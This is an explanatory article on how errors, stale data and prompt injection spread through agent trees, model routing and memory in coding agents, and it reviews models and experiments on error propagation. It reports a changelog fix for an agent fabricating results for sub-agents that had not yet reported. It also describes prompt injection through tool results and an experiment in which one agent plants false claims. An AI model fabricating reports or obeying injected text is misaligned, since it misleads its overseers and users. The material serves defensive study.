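# How sub-agent spawning, model routing and self-modification let corrupted information spread in AI agent systems

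## How agents create agents, choose models and change themselves

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, a memory and a goal. When the model writes text that calls for an action, such as a web search or a change to a file, a surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the model's context. The context is all the text the model reads to produce its next output. The model cannot distinguish a false sentence in its context from a true one unless something else in the context, or in its training, contradicts it.

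Many agents can also create other agents. Creating an agent while a task is running is called spawning. The agent that creates another is the parent, and the new agent is a sub-agent. The root agent, which has no parent, communicates with the user and writes the final answer. If sub-agents can also spawn agents, spawning is recursive and the agents form a tree. A sub-agent's spawn depth is the number of parent-to-child steps between it and the root agent. A parent gives its sub-agent written instructions, called the brief, and the sub-agent returns a written result, called the report. Each transfer of information from one agent to another is a hop.

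Agent systems can also use a router to decide which model handles a request. The router may be a fixed rule, a trained classifier or an agent. Agents can change their own later behaviour by writing to persistent memory (notes, files or databases that outlast one task) or by editing the files that define them. Each of these abilities creates places where corrupted information (content that is false, outdated or planted by an attacker) can enter. In March 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, described sub-agents as a common feature of coding tools.

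### Why developers divide the work

Agents create sub-agents mainly because a context can hold a limited amount of text. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a manual page for the programming agent Claude Code, recommends a sub-agent when a side task would fill the main conversation with logs, search results or file contents that nobody will need again. The sub-agent reads this material in its own context and returns a summary. *Subagents*, from the database company ClickHouse, describes the same design for the company's agent builder, where the parent receives the final answer but none of the steps that led to it.

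A parent agent that receives only the summary "all tests pass" has no test output to check it against unless it reruns the tests. But keeping the sub-agent's context separate can also help. If the sub-agent reads a page full of misleading text, the page stays in that context, and a good summary may leave out the misleading part. Whether dividing the work spreads errors or contains them depends largely on what the summaries include.

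Developers also use sub-agents to work in parallel, with several examining different parts of a program at once. According to Anthropic, this works best when the lines of research do not depend on each other.

Cost is a less straightforward reason to use sub-agents. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the manual page for its coding agent Codex, warns that such workflows use more tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) than comparable runs with one agent, because every sub-agent does its own model and tool work. The savings come from giving some of that work to cheaper models. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, a manual page for an open-source assistant that people reach through chat apps, suggests a cheaper model for sub-agents and a better one for the main agent. The weaker model then reads the raw material and summarizes it for the stronger one.

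### One request through a three-level tree

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to check whether the shop can safely move to the newest version of its payment library and, if so, to make the change. The root agent reads the request and the project's standing instructions. It writes a brief asking a sub-agent at depth 1 to find out what the new version changes and whether the shop's code depends on any of it. That sub-agent spawns two of its own at depth 2. One reads the library's release notes on the web, and the other searches the shop's code.

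Tool results enter at the bottom of the tree. The web reader reduces a long page to one finding, that version 5 removes an old refund function. The code searcher reports that the shop calls this function in two places. The sub-agent at depth 1 combines the two reports and tells the root agent that the upgrade is safe once those two calls change. The root agent makes the change, tells the owner and saves a note to persistent memory that the shop now runs on version 5. A week later, another task starts with this note in its context.

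The root agent received only a summary of a summary of the release notes. Such systems normally work this way. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* specifies that each parent agent receives results only from its direct children and combines them before reporting to the level above.

### Where corrupted information can enter

The path has nine entry points, listed here roughly in the order in which a request meets them.

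1. The request and the standing instructions. The user may be mistaken, and so may the files that load at the start of a run. Most sub-agents in Claude Code load the same instruction files as the main conversation, so one wrong line can reach nearly the whole tree at once. The built-in Explore and Plan sub-agents start without these files. OpenClaw passes a sub-agent the general instruction file but withholds the main agent's memory file.

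2. The agent definition. A file gives each kind of sub-agent its standing prompt, its tools and sometimes its model, and an edit to the file changes every sub-agent of that kind that a parent spawns afterwards.

3. The brief. The parent may omit a condition or pass on a guess as a fact. An ordinary Claude Code sub-agent does not receive the conversation history, so it cannot compare the brief with the user's own words. A fork, which is a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the parent's whole conversation, avoids this loss but inherits any false material the conversation contains.

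4. The choice of model. A router may pick a model that is too weak for the work, or an attacker may word a request so as to influence the choice. No false sentence need enter at this point; the danger is a reader that is more likely to make a mistake or to miss one.

5. Tool results. Web pages, files and command output bring in material from outside. They are also the usual route for prompt injection: instructions hidden in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows.

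6. The report. A sub-agent may misread its source, drop a caveat or describe work that it did not do. In the version of OpenClaw that the older manual page covers, if a sub-agent finished without any reply text, the program passed up a sanitized copy of its latest tool output instead. Outside text could in that case stand in for a report.

7. The merge. A parent that combines several reports may settle a contradiction the wrong way. It may also count one source twice, because two sub-agents read the same page.

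8. Messages and shared files. Sub-agents can affect each other without going through the parent. In Claude Code they start in the main conversation's working directory unless someone gives them an isolated copy, and those with the messaging tool can write to other named agents in the session.

9. Persistent memory. Claude Code can give a sub-agent a memory directory, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index file then become part of the sub-agent's standing prompt in every later run. A conclusion from one task thus turns into part of the starting instructions for the next. Under the scope that Anthropic recommends, colleagues can share these notes along with the code.

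Some products guard some of these points. Claude Code scans each sub-agent's final report before the parent reads it. The scan neutralizes text that imitates the program's own system messages and adds a warning line to some reports, but it never removes or rewords anything. Reports also arrive under a header stating that instructions inside them carry no authority from the user. OpenClaw similarly treats a sub-agent's output as evidence for the parent to weigh. These measures address who may give orders, so a false report can still get through. If the web reader in the shop example had wrongly reported that version 5 removes nothing, the scan would have marked nothing, because the report would contain no orders or imitation system messages.

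### Error, stale information and attack

Corrupted information has three kinds of origin, and Claude Code and OpenClaw provide an example of each. The first is accidental error, which needs no outside influence. The Claude Code changelog for 15 July (Anthropic, 2026) records a change to how Claude describes background agents that are still running. Claude now waits for them to finish "instead of fabricating results". The sub-agents in that case had not yet reported anything, and the false content came from the agent above them.

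Correct information can become stale without anyone making a mistake. A Claude Code sub-agent typically receives a snapshot of the state of the code when it starts, and the snapshot becomes wrong if another agent then changes the code. Permissions can also go stale. An OpenClaw sub-agent keeps a copy of the policy that applied to its requester when the sub-agent was spawned. In some kinds of run, it keeps using that copy after the policy has changed, though other current restrictions still apply to it.

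In a deliberate attack, someone is trying to get a particular result. The day before the change about fabricated results, Anthropic hardened the spawning tool against prompt injection through content that a sub-agent reads.

A defence against one kind of corruption may do nothing against another. A filter for hidden commands won't catch an honest misreading. A second agent may catch a random slip, but it is less likely to catch a planted falsehood if it reads the same planted page. Dating every note helps mainly with outdated information. The kinds are also hard to tell apart after the first handoff between agents. Once an agent has summarised a planted figure in its own words, the figure looks like any other finding. Telling them apart would then require provenance, the record of where information came from and how agents changed it.

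### Which model does the work

Claude Code chooses a sub-agent's model by checking three places in order and using the first model it finds: the parent agent's request to spawn the sub-agent, the sub-agent's definition file, and an environment variable, which is set outside the conversation. If it finds none, it uses the model of the conversation that spawned the sub-agent. When the parent agent names the model, it acts as the router. A user can override this order and force one model on almost all sub-agents. An organisation can block models, in which case Claude Code substitutes a permitted one.

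Under the last rule, a cheap model chosen for one agent near the top can become the model for an entire branch, including agents whose tasks nobody had foreseen when it was chosen. In Anthropic's example, a main conversation on Opus, one of its larger models, starts a reviewer on Haiku, its small and cheap one. Any agent the reviewer spawns also runs on Haiku unless someone specifies otherwise.

In October 2025, Claude Code's built-in Explore sub-agent, which searches code without changing it, ran on Haiku 4.5, while the main conversation ran on the larger Sonnet 4.5 by default, according to Catherine Wu, Anthropic's product manager for Claude Code, quoted in Willison (2025). Anthropic changed this on 1 July 2026, and Explore now uses the model of the conversation that spawned it. The exception is when that conversation runs on Fable, the top model in the range, and the user connects through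 a Claude subscription, an Anthropic developer account or a standard gateway. Explore then runs on Opus. For users who connect through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms, it stays on Fable.

Before July 2026, a small model searched the code for a larger one by default. Results from tests of that default may not carry over to the present one. Users can restore something like the old arrangement by defining their own Explore agent that runs on Haiku.

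The model can also change mid-task. If a user has set up fallback models and the assigned model becomes unavailable, Claude Code moves the sub-agent to the next model that accepts the request. The sub-agent's report then opens with a line naming the replacement, which can help the parent agent trace where the output came from.

### How deep and how wide the trees can grow

Anthropic repeatedly changed Claude Code's limits on sub-agents in the summer of 2026. Version 2.1.172, released on 10 June, first let sub-agents spawn their own, down to five levels. Anthropic (2026) explained in that week's release notes that the cap was meant to prevent runaway trees. On 17 July it added a limit of 200 spawns per session to prevent runaway delegation loops. Version 2.1.217, released on 21 July, turned nesting off by default and allowed at most 20 sub-agents at once (Classmethod, *Claude Code v2.1.217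 Major Updates*, 2026). On 24 July Anthropic turned nesting back on with a default depth of three, which users can change, and on 7 August it removed the limit of 200 spawns.

| Product | Default depth | Children per agent | Running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (November 2026) | 3 | no separate limit given | 20 |
| OpenClaw (September 2026) | 5 | 5 active | 8 |
| Codex (June 2026) | 1 | no separate limit given | 6 open threads |
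| ClickHouse agent builder | 5 (maximum) | 10 kinds to choose from | not given |

These figures don't apply to some features, such as Claude Code's dynamic workflows, which can direct tens to hundreds of agents and have their own limits.

OpenClaw's defaults allow a simple calculation. If every agent above the bottom level spawns five children, a tree with five levels below the root contains

5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents.

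A tree with *b* children per agent and *d* levels has *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ sub-agents. At Claude Code's default depth of three, five children per agent would make 155 sub-agents.

With a cap of eight sub-agents running at once, OpenClaw would need at least 489 rounds to run the full tree of 3,905, and more if parents keep their slots while waiting for their children. The concurrency cap therefore slows a large tree down but does not limit its total size. The total can exceed 3,905, because the limit of five covers only active children, and an agent whose children have finished can spawn more. Claude Code also has no limit on the total number of sub-agents in a session. OpenAI says that capping open threads in Codex does not remove the cost and unpredictability of deeper recursion, in which a broad instruction can turn into repeated rounds of spawning.

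Few tasks would need a tree nearly this large. But agents sometimes delegate more than they need to, and in July 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code so that sub-agents would less often hand their entire task to another sub-agent. Each such handover adds two hops, a brief and a report, without dividing the work.

The shape of the full tree matters for corrupted information as much as its size. Four in five sub-agents are at the bottom of the tree, and anything they find takes five hops to reach the root agent. The root agent reads five reports, each of which condenses the work of 781 sub-agents. The concurrency cap doesn't change these distances, but it makes the tree take longer to finish, so more of what the first sub-agents read may be out of date by the time the root agent writes its answer.

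## Mathematical models of loss and corruption across layers

In a full tree with five levels below the root, a finding from the bottom takes five hops to reach the root agent. Suppose that each hop corrupts a message with probability *p*, and that what happens at one hop has no bearing on the others. The message then survives *h* hops intact with probability (1 − p)^h, so the chance of at least one corruption is

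1 − (1 − p)^h.

If *p* is 2%, five hops give a chance of 9.6% and 20 hops give 33%. In the online shop example, two briefs went down the tree and two reports came back before the root agent changed any code, and those four hops give 7.8%.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, derives the formula for chains of language-model agents from three assumptions: errors at different agents are independent, all agents have the same error rate, and no agent repairs an earlier agent's mistake. In practice these hold only roughly. Unequal error rates are easy to handle by multiplying the agents' individual chances of success, but dependent errors are harder to account for. Agents that run on the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, which concentrates their errors in fewer runs and makes the chance of at least one error lower than the formula gives.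 Repairs also make a wrong final result less likely. Maloyan therefore treats the formula as a coarse upper bound.

### Errors that grow, fade or circulate

The formula does not cover what happens after a message is corrupted, when the next agent might reject the error or build on it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure how each agent responds. They run the same task twice, once with a planted error, and have another model score how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. They use these scores to fit a matrix for each agent that converts a change in its input into a change in its output, with separate entries for factual errors, hallucination, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance. They then combine the matrices along the paths through the system to predict the change in the final output.

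In the simplest version of this idea, each agent multiplies the size of an error by a single number. After five agents, about 3% of the error is left if that number is 0.5, but the error grows to about two and a half times its original size if the number is 1.2. The number of hops is therefore a poor guide to risk unless one also knows how the agents along the way respond. Yu and colleagues tested the full model on six kinds of workflow with three Qwen models. Its predictions had a mean rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression.

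The way agents are connected also affects whether errors spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models errors as an infection that agents catch from the messages they read. The risk is roughly an agent's susceptibility times the network's spectral radius (a measure of how it is wired), divided by the rate at which errors fade. A small error spreads if the result is above 1. Five agents that all read each other's messages have a spectral radius of 4. A parent that exchanges messages in both directions with four sub-agents has a radius of 2. If reports only travel up a tree of agents, the radius is 0 because an error can't return to an agent that has already passed it on. The error may still do enough harm by reaching the root once.

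### How much reaches the root agent

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) models the loss that occurs when a true report omits the one finding that mattered, as well as corruption.

Suppose a task needs *N* separate findings, such as facts, file contents or test results. An agent receives *b* items, writes one summary and passes it up the tree. Each item independently survives into the summary with probability r(b), so a summary carries b × r(b) items on average. If r(b) were 1/b, every summary would carry one item on average, and so would the final answer, whatever the shape of the tree or the size of *N*.

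Rong He assumes instead that retention follows a power law:

r(b) = C × b^(−δ).

Here *C* is the chance that an item survives when it is the only one, and δ sets how quickly that chance falls as items crowd together. Now arrange the agents in *k* tiers, counting the root as one, and share the work evenly. Each agent handles b = N^(1/k) items, and a finding has to survive *k* summaries. Its chance of doing so is

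(C × N^(−δ/k))^k = C^k × N^(−δ).

The crowding term N^(−δ) no longer depends on the number of tiers, because smaller contexts reduce crowding at each tier but the finding has to pass through more tiers, and the two effects cancel exactly. Each tier still introduces a loss factor of *C*.

Delegation adds a second cost, because a sub-agent may misunderstand its brief. Let μ be the probability that a brief produces the work the parent asked for. A tree with *k* tiers has k − 1 levels of briefs, so the expected number of findings in the final answer, which Rong He calls the yield, is

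Y = C^k × μ^(k−1) × N^(1−δ).

Neither *C* nor μ can exceed 1, so a single flat agent (k = 1) always has the highest yield. This result contradicts the usual argument that splitting a task into small contexts preserves information that one crowded context would lose.

The case for depth rests on the root agent's context, which lasts for the whole task. A sub-agent's context disappears when the sub-agent finishes, along with any errors that it did not report. If each item that enters the root's context is wrong with probability ε, the context stays free of errors with probability

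(1 − ε)^(N^(1/k)).

Rong He calls this root integrity. A flat agent takes in all *N* findings, while the root of a deeper tree takes in only N^(1/k) summaries.

### Where the constants come from

Rong He estimated all three constants from public records, without running new agents. The estimate of δ uses 600 runs of a production research agent that searched the web to answer questions from six public collections. The searches returned 98,768 web addresses. For each one, Rong He recorded how many addresses were already in the context and whether the agent ever used the new one. Addresses that arrive late have fewer chances to be used, so the analysis compares only addresses with a similar number of chances left. The fit gives δ = 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.38. When use is instead measured by whether an address appears in the final answer, the estimate is 0.40.

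The decline is less regular than the paper describes. For addresses with at least 12 chances left, the share that the agent used rises again once the context holds more than 250 addresses, so a power law fits the most crowded contexts only roughly.

*C* is 0.571, measured from the same runs. A search returned a single result 550 times, and in 57.1% of those cases the agent's next turn named the result's address or distinctive words from its title. This measure also counts useless results that the agent rightly ignored as lost, so the true loss of useful findings is probably smaller.

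Rong He estimated μ from 1,012 labelled benchmark runs of multi-agent systems. The labels record whether agents misunderstood or ignored one another during a run, but not at which handoff. Rong He counted the handoffs in each run and fitted the compounding formula, with a separate baseline for each framework (the software that organises the agents). The estimated failure rate is 6.1% per brief, which makes μ = 0.939.

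This fit also tests the compounding formula, which requires that runs with more handoffs fail more often. They did, but nearly all the evidence comes from one framework, Magentic. In three of the five frameworks, the number of handoffs barely varied.

### A task with 100 findings

With N = 100 findings and ε = 0.02, a flat agent carries about 12 of them (0.571 × 100^0.66) into its answer. In a two-tier system, ten sub-agents handle ten findings each, and the root agent reads their ten summaries.

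| Tiers | Findings in the answer | Items entering the root's context | Chance that the context is clean | Findings × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 100 | 0.13 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 10 | 0.82 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 3.1 |

Adding the second tier loses almost half the findings but makes a clean context six times as likely. Rong He looks for the number of tiers that maximises the product in the last column. Here that number is two. At the same error rate, the optimum rises slowly with the size of the task, to three tiers for 10,000 findings and four for a million.

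A spawn depth of one gives two tiers, and a depth of two gives three. Claude Code's default depth limit of three allows four tiers, and OpenClaw's default of five allows six. Under the model, six tiers suit only tasks with around ten billion findings.

For small tasks, the best number of tiers depends more on ε. Rong He found that the median Claude Code session takes in 22 tool results. With 22 findings, a flat agent has the best product if ε is 0.02, but two tiers do if ε is 0.046, the rate at which tools in those sessions returned errors.

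### If a summary inherits the errors beneath it

The gain in integrity depends on the strong assumption that ε is the same for a summary of ten findings as for a single finding. The figure of 0.82 therefore requires that only 2% of the summaries are wrong, even though each condenses ten findings that each have a 2% chance of being wrong. A sub-agent might achieve this if it checks its findings and discards the bad ones, but not if it simply passes on what it reads.

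Rong He does not work out the opposite case, and the derivation that follows is not from the paper. Suppose a summary is wrong whenever any finding beneath it is wrong. In a tree with *k* tiers, each summary that the root agent reads covers N^(1−1/k) findings, so it is correct with probability (1 − ε)^(N^(1−1/k)). The root agent reads N^(1/k) such summaries. The probability that all of them are correct is

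[(1 − ε)^(N^(1−1/k))]^(N^(1/k)) = (1 − ε)^N.

This is the flat agent's root integrity. In the example, each summary is correct with probability 0.82, and all ten are correct with probability 0.13. Depth no longer improves integrity, but it still causes findings to be lost. If sub-agents also add their own mistakes, the deeper tree has lower integrity than the flat agent.

Real sub-agents probably fall between the two cases, partly because they omit most of their findings. With the measured constants, a sub-agent with ten findings passes on an average of 2.6. If it drops true and false findings at the same rate, about 5% of summaries contain a false finding, and the probability that the root's context contains none is 0.59. This improves on 0.13, but only because the sub-agents discard about three-quarters of the evidence, and 2% of the findings they pass on are still false.

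For this task, two tiers have a better product than a flat agent as long as fewer than 13% of summaries are wrong. That share is 2% under Rong He's assumption and 18% under full inheritance of errors. The advice to use two tiers therefore holds under some inheritance, but not under full inheritance.

### Limits of the model, and a rival

Rong He acknowledges several weaknesses in the model. The constant *C* describes how a search result passes into an agent's next turn, but the model uses it at every tier, even where a sub-agent passes on a whole report, which is a different kind of object from a search result. The estimate of δ comes from one agent design. The model also treats each finding as surviving independently, whereas real summaries drop related items together.

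The data don't follow a single power law. For batches of 5 to 41 search results, the agent's next turn mentioned about a third of the results, regardless of batch size. The heavier losses came later, as the context filled. If a summariser could keep nearly everything up to some number of items, splitting the work into batches of that size would not reduce the yield.

Rong He's estimate of μ probably makes delegation look worse than it is. Runs that go wrong tend to loop, so they contain more handoffs. The model also counts a misunderstood brief as a total loss, although the sub-agent usually returns something useful.

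The integrity term has a more serious problem, since it counts a context with one wrong fact as a complete failure, which Rong He calls too harsh. If a wrong finding instead has no effect on the others, the flat agent in the example delivers 11.7 correct findings and the two-tier tree delivers 6.3, so depth no longer helps. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the task. One false statement about the payment library could break the shop's checkout, while one bad source in a long survey might do little damage.

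Depth can also help by saving tokens. In the production sessions, a flat agent's total input grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 1.39, because the agent rereads much of the earlier material in each round. A two-tier system can therefore look for more findings with the same token budget. Rong He calculates that it overtakes the flat agent at 403 findings. This advantage does not depend on the assumption about errors in summaries.

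*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) argues that an ideal agent with the full context would do at least as well as one that receives only sub-agents' messages. The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Sub-agents' messages are a function of the full context, so they cannot contain more information about the correct answer than that context does.

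In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) object that such results assume an agent uses a long context as well as a short one. In their model, a task is a chain of steps, and the chance of a mistake at each step rises with the amount of text in the context. Fresh agents avoid that rise but lose something at each handoff, so splitting the task helps only when the harm from a longer context exceeds the loss from handoffs. In their illustrative example, an agent processes a ledger one transaction at a time. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of steps, while a single agent that keeps its whole history fails on 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th.

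They then ran a ledger task with one model. They measured context decline and handoff loss separately, and used the results to predict that splitting the work into five-step pieces would do better than leaving it whole from a depth of ten steps. Splitting did do better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They ran nothing shorter than 20 steps, so the predicted crossover at ten steps remains untested.

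The two models disagree largely because they describe different tasks. Rong He's agents must pass many separate findings to the top layer, and every summary loses some. A ledger agent mainly needs the current state of the accounts, which fits in a short note. Depth should therefore be less harmful in tasks where a short text can replace the full history.

### Redundancy and what it requires

The study of systems built from unreliable parts is much older than language models. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that appeared in print in 1956, considered circuits whose gates sometimes give the wrong output. A gate is a component that computes one yes-or-no output from its inputs. If a yes-or-no message passes through a series of gates that each flip it with probability *e*, its chance of still being right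 after *s* gates is

1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2e)^s.

With *e* at 2%, the message is right 56% of the time after 50 gates. With more gates, the figure levels off at one half because a second flip restores the original answer. A false sentence in a report doesn't tend to become true again through further errors.

Von Neumann's remedy was a majority gate, which takes three inputs and outputs the value that at least two of them share. Suppose each input is wrong with probability *q* and the gate itself fails with probability *e*. In general, the output's error rate can be as high as e + 3q, so errors add up from layer to layer. But if the three inputs should all carry the same message and their errors are independent, the output is wrong with probability

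e + (1 − 2e)(3q² − 2q³).

When each input is wrong 10% of the time (q) and the voting gate fails 2% of the time (e), the general upper bound on the output's error rate is 32%. If the three inputs are independent, the error rate falls to 4.7%. This method stops working if the gates fail one time in six or more, because the vote then introduces at least as much error as it removes.

Von Neumann showed how to build a reliable version of any circuit if the error rate of its parts is below a stricter threshold, though the reliable version needed far more parts. Tripling the parts at each layer soon becomes impossible, so he used bundles of lines that carry the same message. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) credits Dobrushin and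 Ortyukov with a rigorous proof that the overhead grows only with the logarithm of the circuit's size.

Evans and Schulman (1999), in *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, proved that a noisy gate can pass on only part of the information it receives, whatever the circuit's design. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, works through their proof and gives the maximum share as (1 − 2e)² for a gate that errs at rate e in both directions. At an error rate of 2%, each gate passes on at most 92% of the information, so less than 2% remains after 50 gates in a row.

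Information can also travel along several paths at once, and their contributions add up. Whether a large circuit can work reliably depends on the share of information each gate passes on, multiplied by the number of inputs per gate. If this product is 1 or less, the output's relation to the correct answer fades as the number of inputs to the circuit grows. For gates with three inputs, the error rate per gate has to stay below about 21%. Evans and Schulman also showed that a reliable circuit built from noisy gates must be deeper than one built from perfect gates, with the extra layers correcting errors.

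Rong He points out that the critical product has the same form as b × r(b) = 1 in the agent model, but the mechanism is the opposite. Extra inputs protect a circuit because they carry copies of the same information, whereas an agent's children usually do different work. In the shop example, one sub-agent learned which function version 5 removes and another found where the shop calls it. The answer depends on both reports, and a majority vote can't correct an error in either one. This is von Neumann's general case, in which the error rates of the inputs add up.

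A parent agent can create redundancy by giving several sub-agents the same task. If three of them read the release notes and each misreads them 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time, provided their errors are independent. Maloyan notes that models with overlapping training data can't be fully independent, because they acquire common biases. In a simple case that Anchan and Sen use, the vote's error rate can't fall below the rate of failures that all the agents share. If each agent has an error rate of 10% and the correlation between their failures is 0.3, that minimum is 3%, however many agents vote.

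Von Neumann's bundles had the same problem. The output of each majority gate splits into three identical lines, and if all three fed the same gate in the next layer, one mistake would supply all three votes. The design therefore shuffles the lines between layers so that each gate's inputs come from different gates. Three sub-agents that read the same false web page lack this separation, so the page's error can supply all three of their votes.

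## Experiments on how accidental errors travel between agents

To study how agents respond to mistakes in the text they read, some researchers let agents make their own mistakes and track them from one agent to the next, while others plant a known fault and see how far it spreads. Errors spread in some experiments but not in others, and much of the difference seems to come from what the later agents could see and check.

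### A chain in which errors shrank

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of agents, half with two agents and half with three. The first agent answered a question, the second rewrote the answer, and in the longer chains a third rewrote it again. The questions covered ten subjects, including photosynthesis, DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. The agents ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B.

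The team scored each answer for hallucination, meaning fluent statements that are false or lack support. A language model first split the answer into single claims. A program then compared each claim with a set of verified facts on the subject and gave it the score

r = ((1 − s) + λψ) / (1 + λ),

where *s* is the claim's similarity in meaning to the closest verified fact, ψ is its resemblance to known kinds of false claim, and λ sets how much that resemblance counts. Separately, a language model judged how likely each claim was to be a hallucination. The final score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the two methods, with more weight on the fact comparison where the matches are good. A score of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the claims are false. A true claim that resembles none of the verified facts raises the score, and deleting a doubtful claim lowers it.

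The average score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains. Factual accuracy, measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over three agents. What happened to individual claims helps to explain both changes. Across all handoffs, 35.2% of the tracked cases were corrections, 19.4% were hallucinations that the next agent weakened, 21.3% were hallucinations that survived unchanged, and 7.3% were hallucinations that got worse. But agents also deleted claims outright (11.4%) and sometimes distorted or needlessly removed a true one (3.8%).

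Automatic scoring of this kind can also mistake a correction for an error. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a test in which three agents planned a trip and one had the wrong destination. The judge marked the other agents down for pointing out the mistake.

A larger problem is that the fall in the score partly reflects differences between the models. The averages for each model match the averages for each position in the chain to six decimal places, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third. Jamshidi and colleagues also compared different orders. Chains that ended with LLaMA finished at 0.263 and 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it answered first, so it did better when given two other models' drafts, but the gain is only a little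 over half of the main reported fall. Its accuracy was about 0.79 in either position, so the small loss of accuracy may also come from differences between the models.

Some of the remaining gain may come from revision alone, since a single agent that revised its own answer scored 0.371. The subject mattered more than the number of agents. Average scores ranged from 0.265 for photosynthesis to 0.487 for black holes, a larger difference than the gain from using three agents.

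The study's design includes chains of five and seven agents and runs with planted errors, but the paper reports no separate results for either. In the paper's equations, each agent's score is a fixed share of the previous agent's score plus a constant that depends on the prompt. If that share is below one, the score should level off instead of falling to zero. The longer chains would have tested this prediction. Chains of three agents are too short to show where the score levels off, or whether later agents begin to add errors again.

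### When the next agent sees only a report

Each agent in those chains read the original question and everything that earlier agents had written, but a parent in a spawning tree often reads only the last report. The root agent in the shop example therefore could not have noticed if an agent below it had dropped a caveat from the release notes.

The questions also made errors easier to correct. Models know a good deal about photosynthesis from training, so a later agent can recognise a false claim about it without any documents. An agent can't check claims about a shop's code or last week's release notes this way.

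*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tested a setup closer to the tree, a chain of four agents for financial reports. A researcher extracted figures from company filings and an analyst computed changes and ratios, followed by a writer and a reviewer. Each agent received only the previous agent's text. After the researcher had finished, a program altered 346 figures across 140 questions, shifting dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points.

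With no checks, 60.7% of the false figures survived to the end. The reviewer had no access to the filings, so it could check only whether the report was internally consistent, and a growth rate that the analyst correctly computed from a false figure is consistent with that figure. The errors also became harder to spot. GPT-4o, acting as an outside auditor without access to the sources, flagged 72.0% of them in the researcher's text and 50.9% in the reviewer's. Most of that drop happened before the text reached the reviewer, as figures were turned into ratios and then into prose.

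Checking the figures against reference values after every handoff cut error survival to 16.2%. The check after the researcher caught 75.4% of the errors by itself, and all three checks together caught 76.9%. When the same check ran only at the end, survival was 58.4%. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But the comparison is uneven because the check at the end could flag an error but could not get it corrected. In another of their experiments, a similar program could still detect 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's text, so a final check that sent the report back for revision might have removed many of them.

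In about a third of the cases that the early checks caught, the next agent removed the false figure but did not replace it with the correct one, which left a gap in the report.

### Agreement that looks like evidence

Agents that exchange drafts over several rounds can create false support for a claim. Suppose one agent makes a mistake and two others repeat it. A fourth agent now sees three colleagues in agreement, although the claim has only one origin. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, models this by giving each agent a probability of adopting a claim from another agent:

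P = σ(β₁c − β₂D + β₃S).

Here *c* is how confidently the other agent states the claim, *D* is how much the two agents' outputs disagree, and *S* reflects the other agent's position in the network. The β terms are weights, and σ converts any number into a probability. The formula has no term for whether the claim is true, so a confident falsehood from a well-connected agent spreads as easily as a confident truth. Each new adoption also reduces the disagreement that might have stopped the next one.

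In the experiment, six agents running on three models exchanged answers to 1,317 factual questions for five rounds. Without interference, the hallucination rate did not grow. The rate in the last round was 0.94 times the rate in the first according to one of the paper's tables, and 1.00 times according to another. The rate itself was low, though the tables also differ on its value, giving either 1.8% or 0.6%.

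The group's rate grew only when Jamshidi interfered with the agents. When one of the six fed in false claims from the start, the rate rose from 8.2% to 14.6% over the five rounds. An honest agent with a badly wrong source might have a similar effect, though it would probably be less persistent. The rate rose more steeply, from 8.9% to 16.4%, when the component that verified claims was biased towards accepting false ones. The experiment supports the idea that repetition can entrench a persistent fault, but not that agents in a group ordinarily convince each other of errors.

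Jamshidi's defence verifies claims against outside evidence, gives less weight to agents with a record of false claims and excludes the worst of them. In the runs with interference, it lowered the hallucination rate from 11.8% to 7.2%. When each part ran alone, verification lowered the rate the most, to 8.9%, compared with 9.7% for weighting and 10.4% for exclusion. But the defence depends on an accurate verifier. With 30% of the verifier's decisions scrambled, the rate was 11.9%, about the same as with no defence.

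### A parent that checks and a parent that joins

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs. They tested 260 combinations across nine models and six sets of tasks, keeping prompts, tools and token budgets equal. In the independent design, agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, a lead agent assigns the work and cross-checks the results. In the decentralised design, agents debate with one another, and the hybrid design combines a lead agent with some of this debate.

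| Design | Error amplification | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

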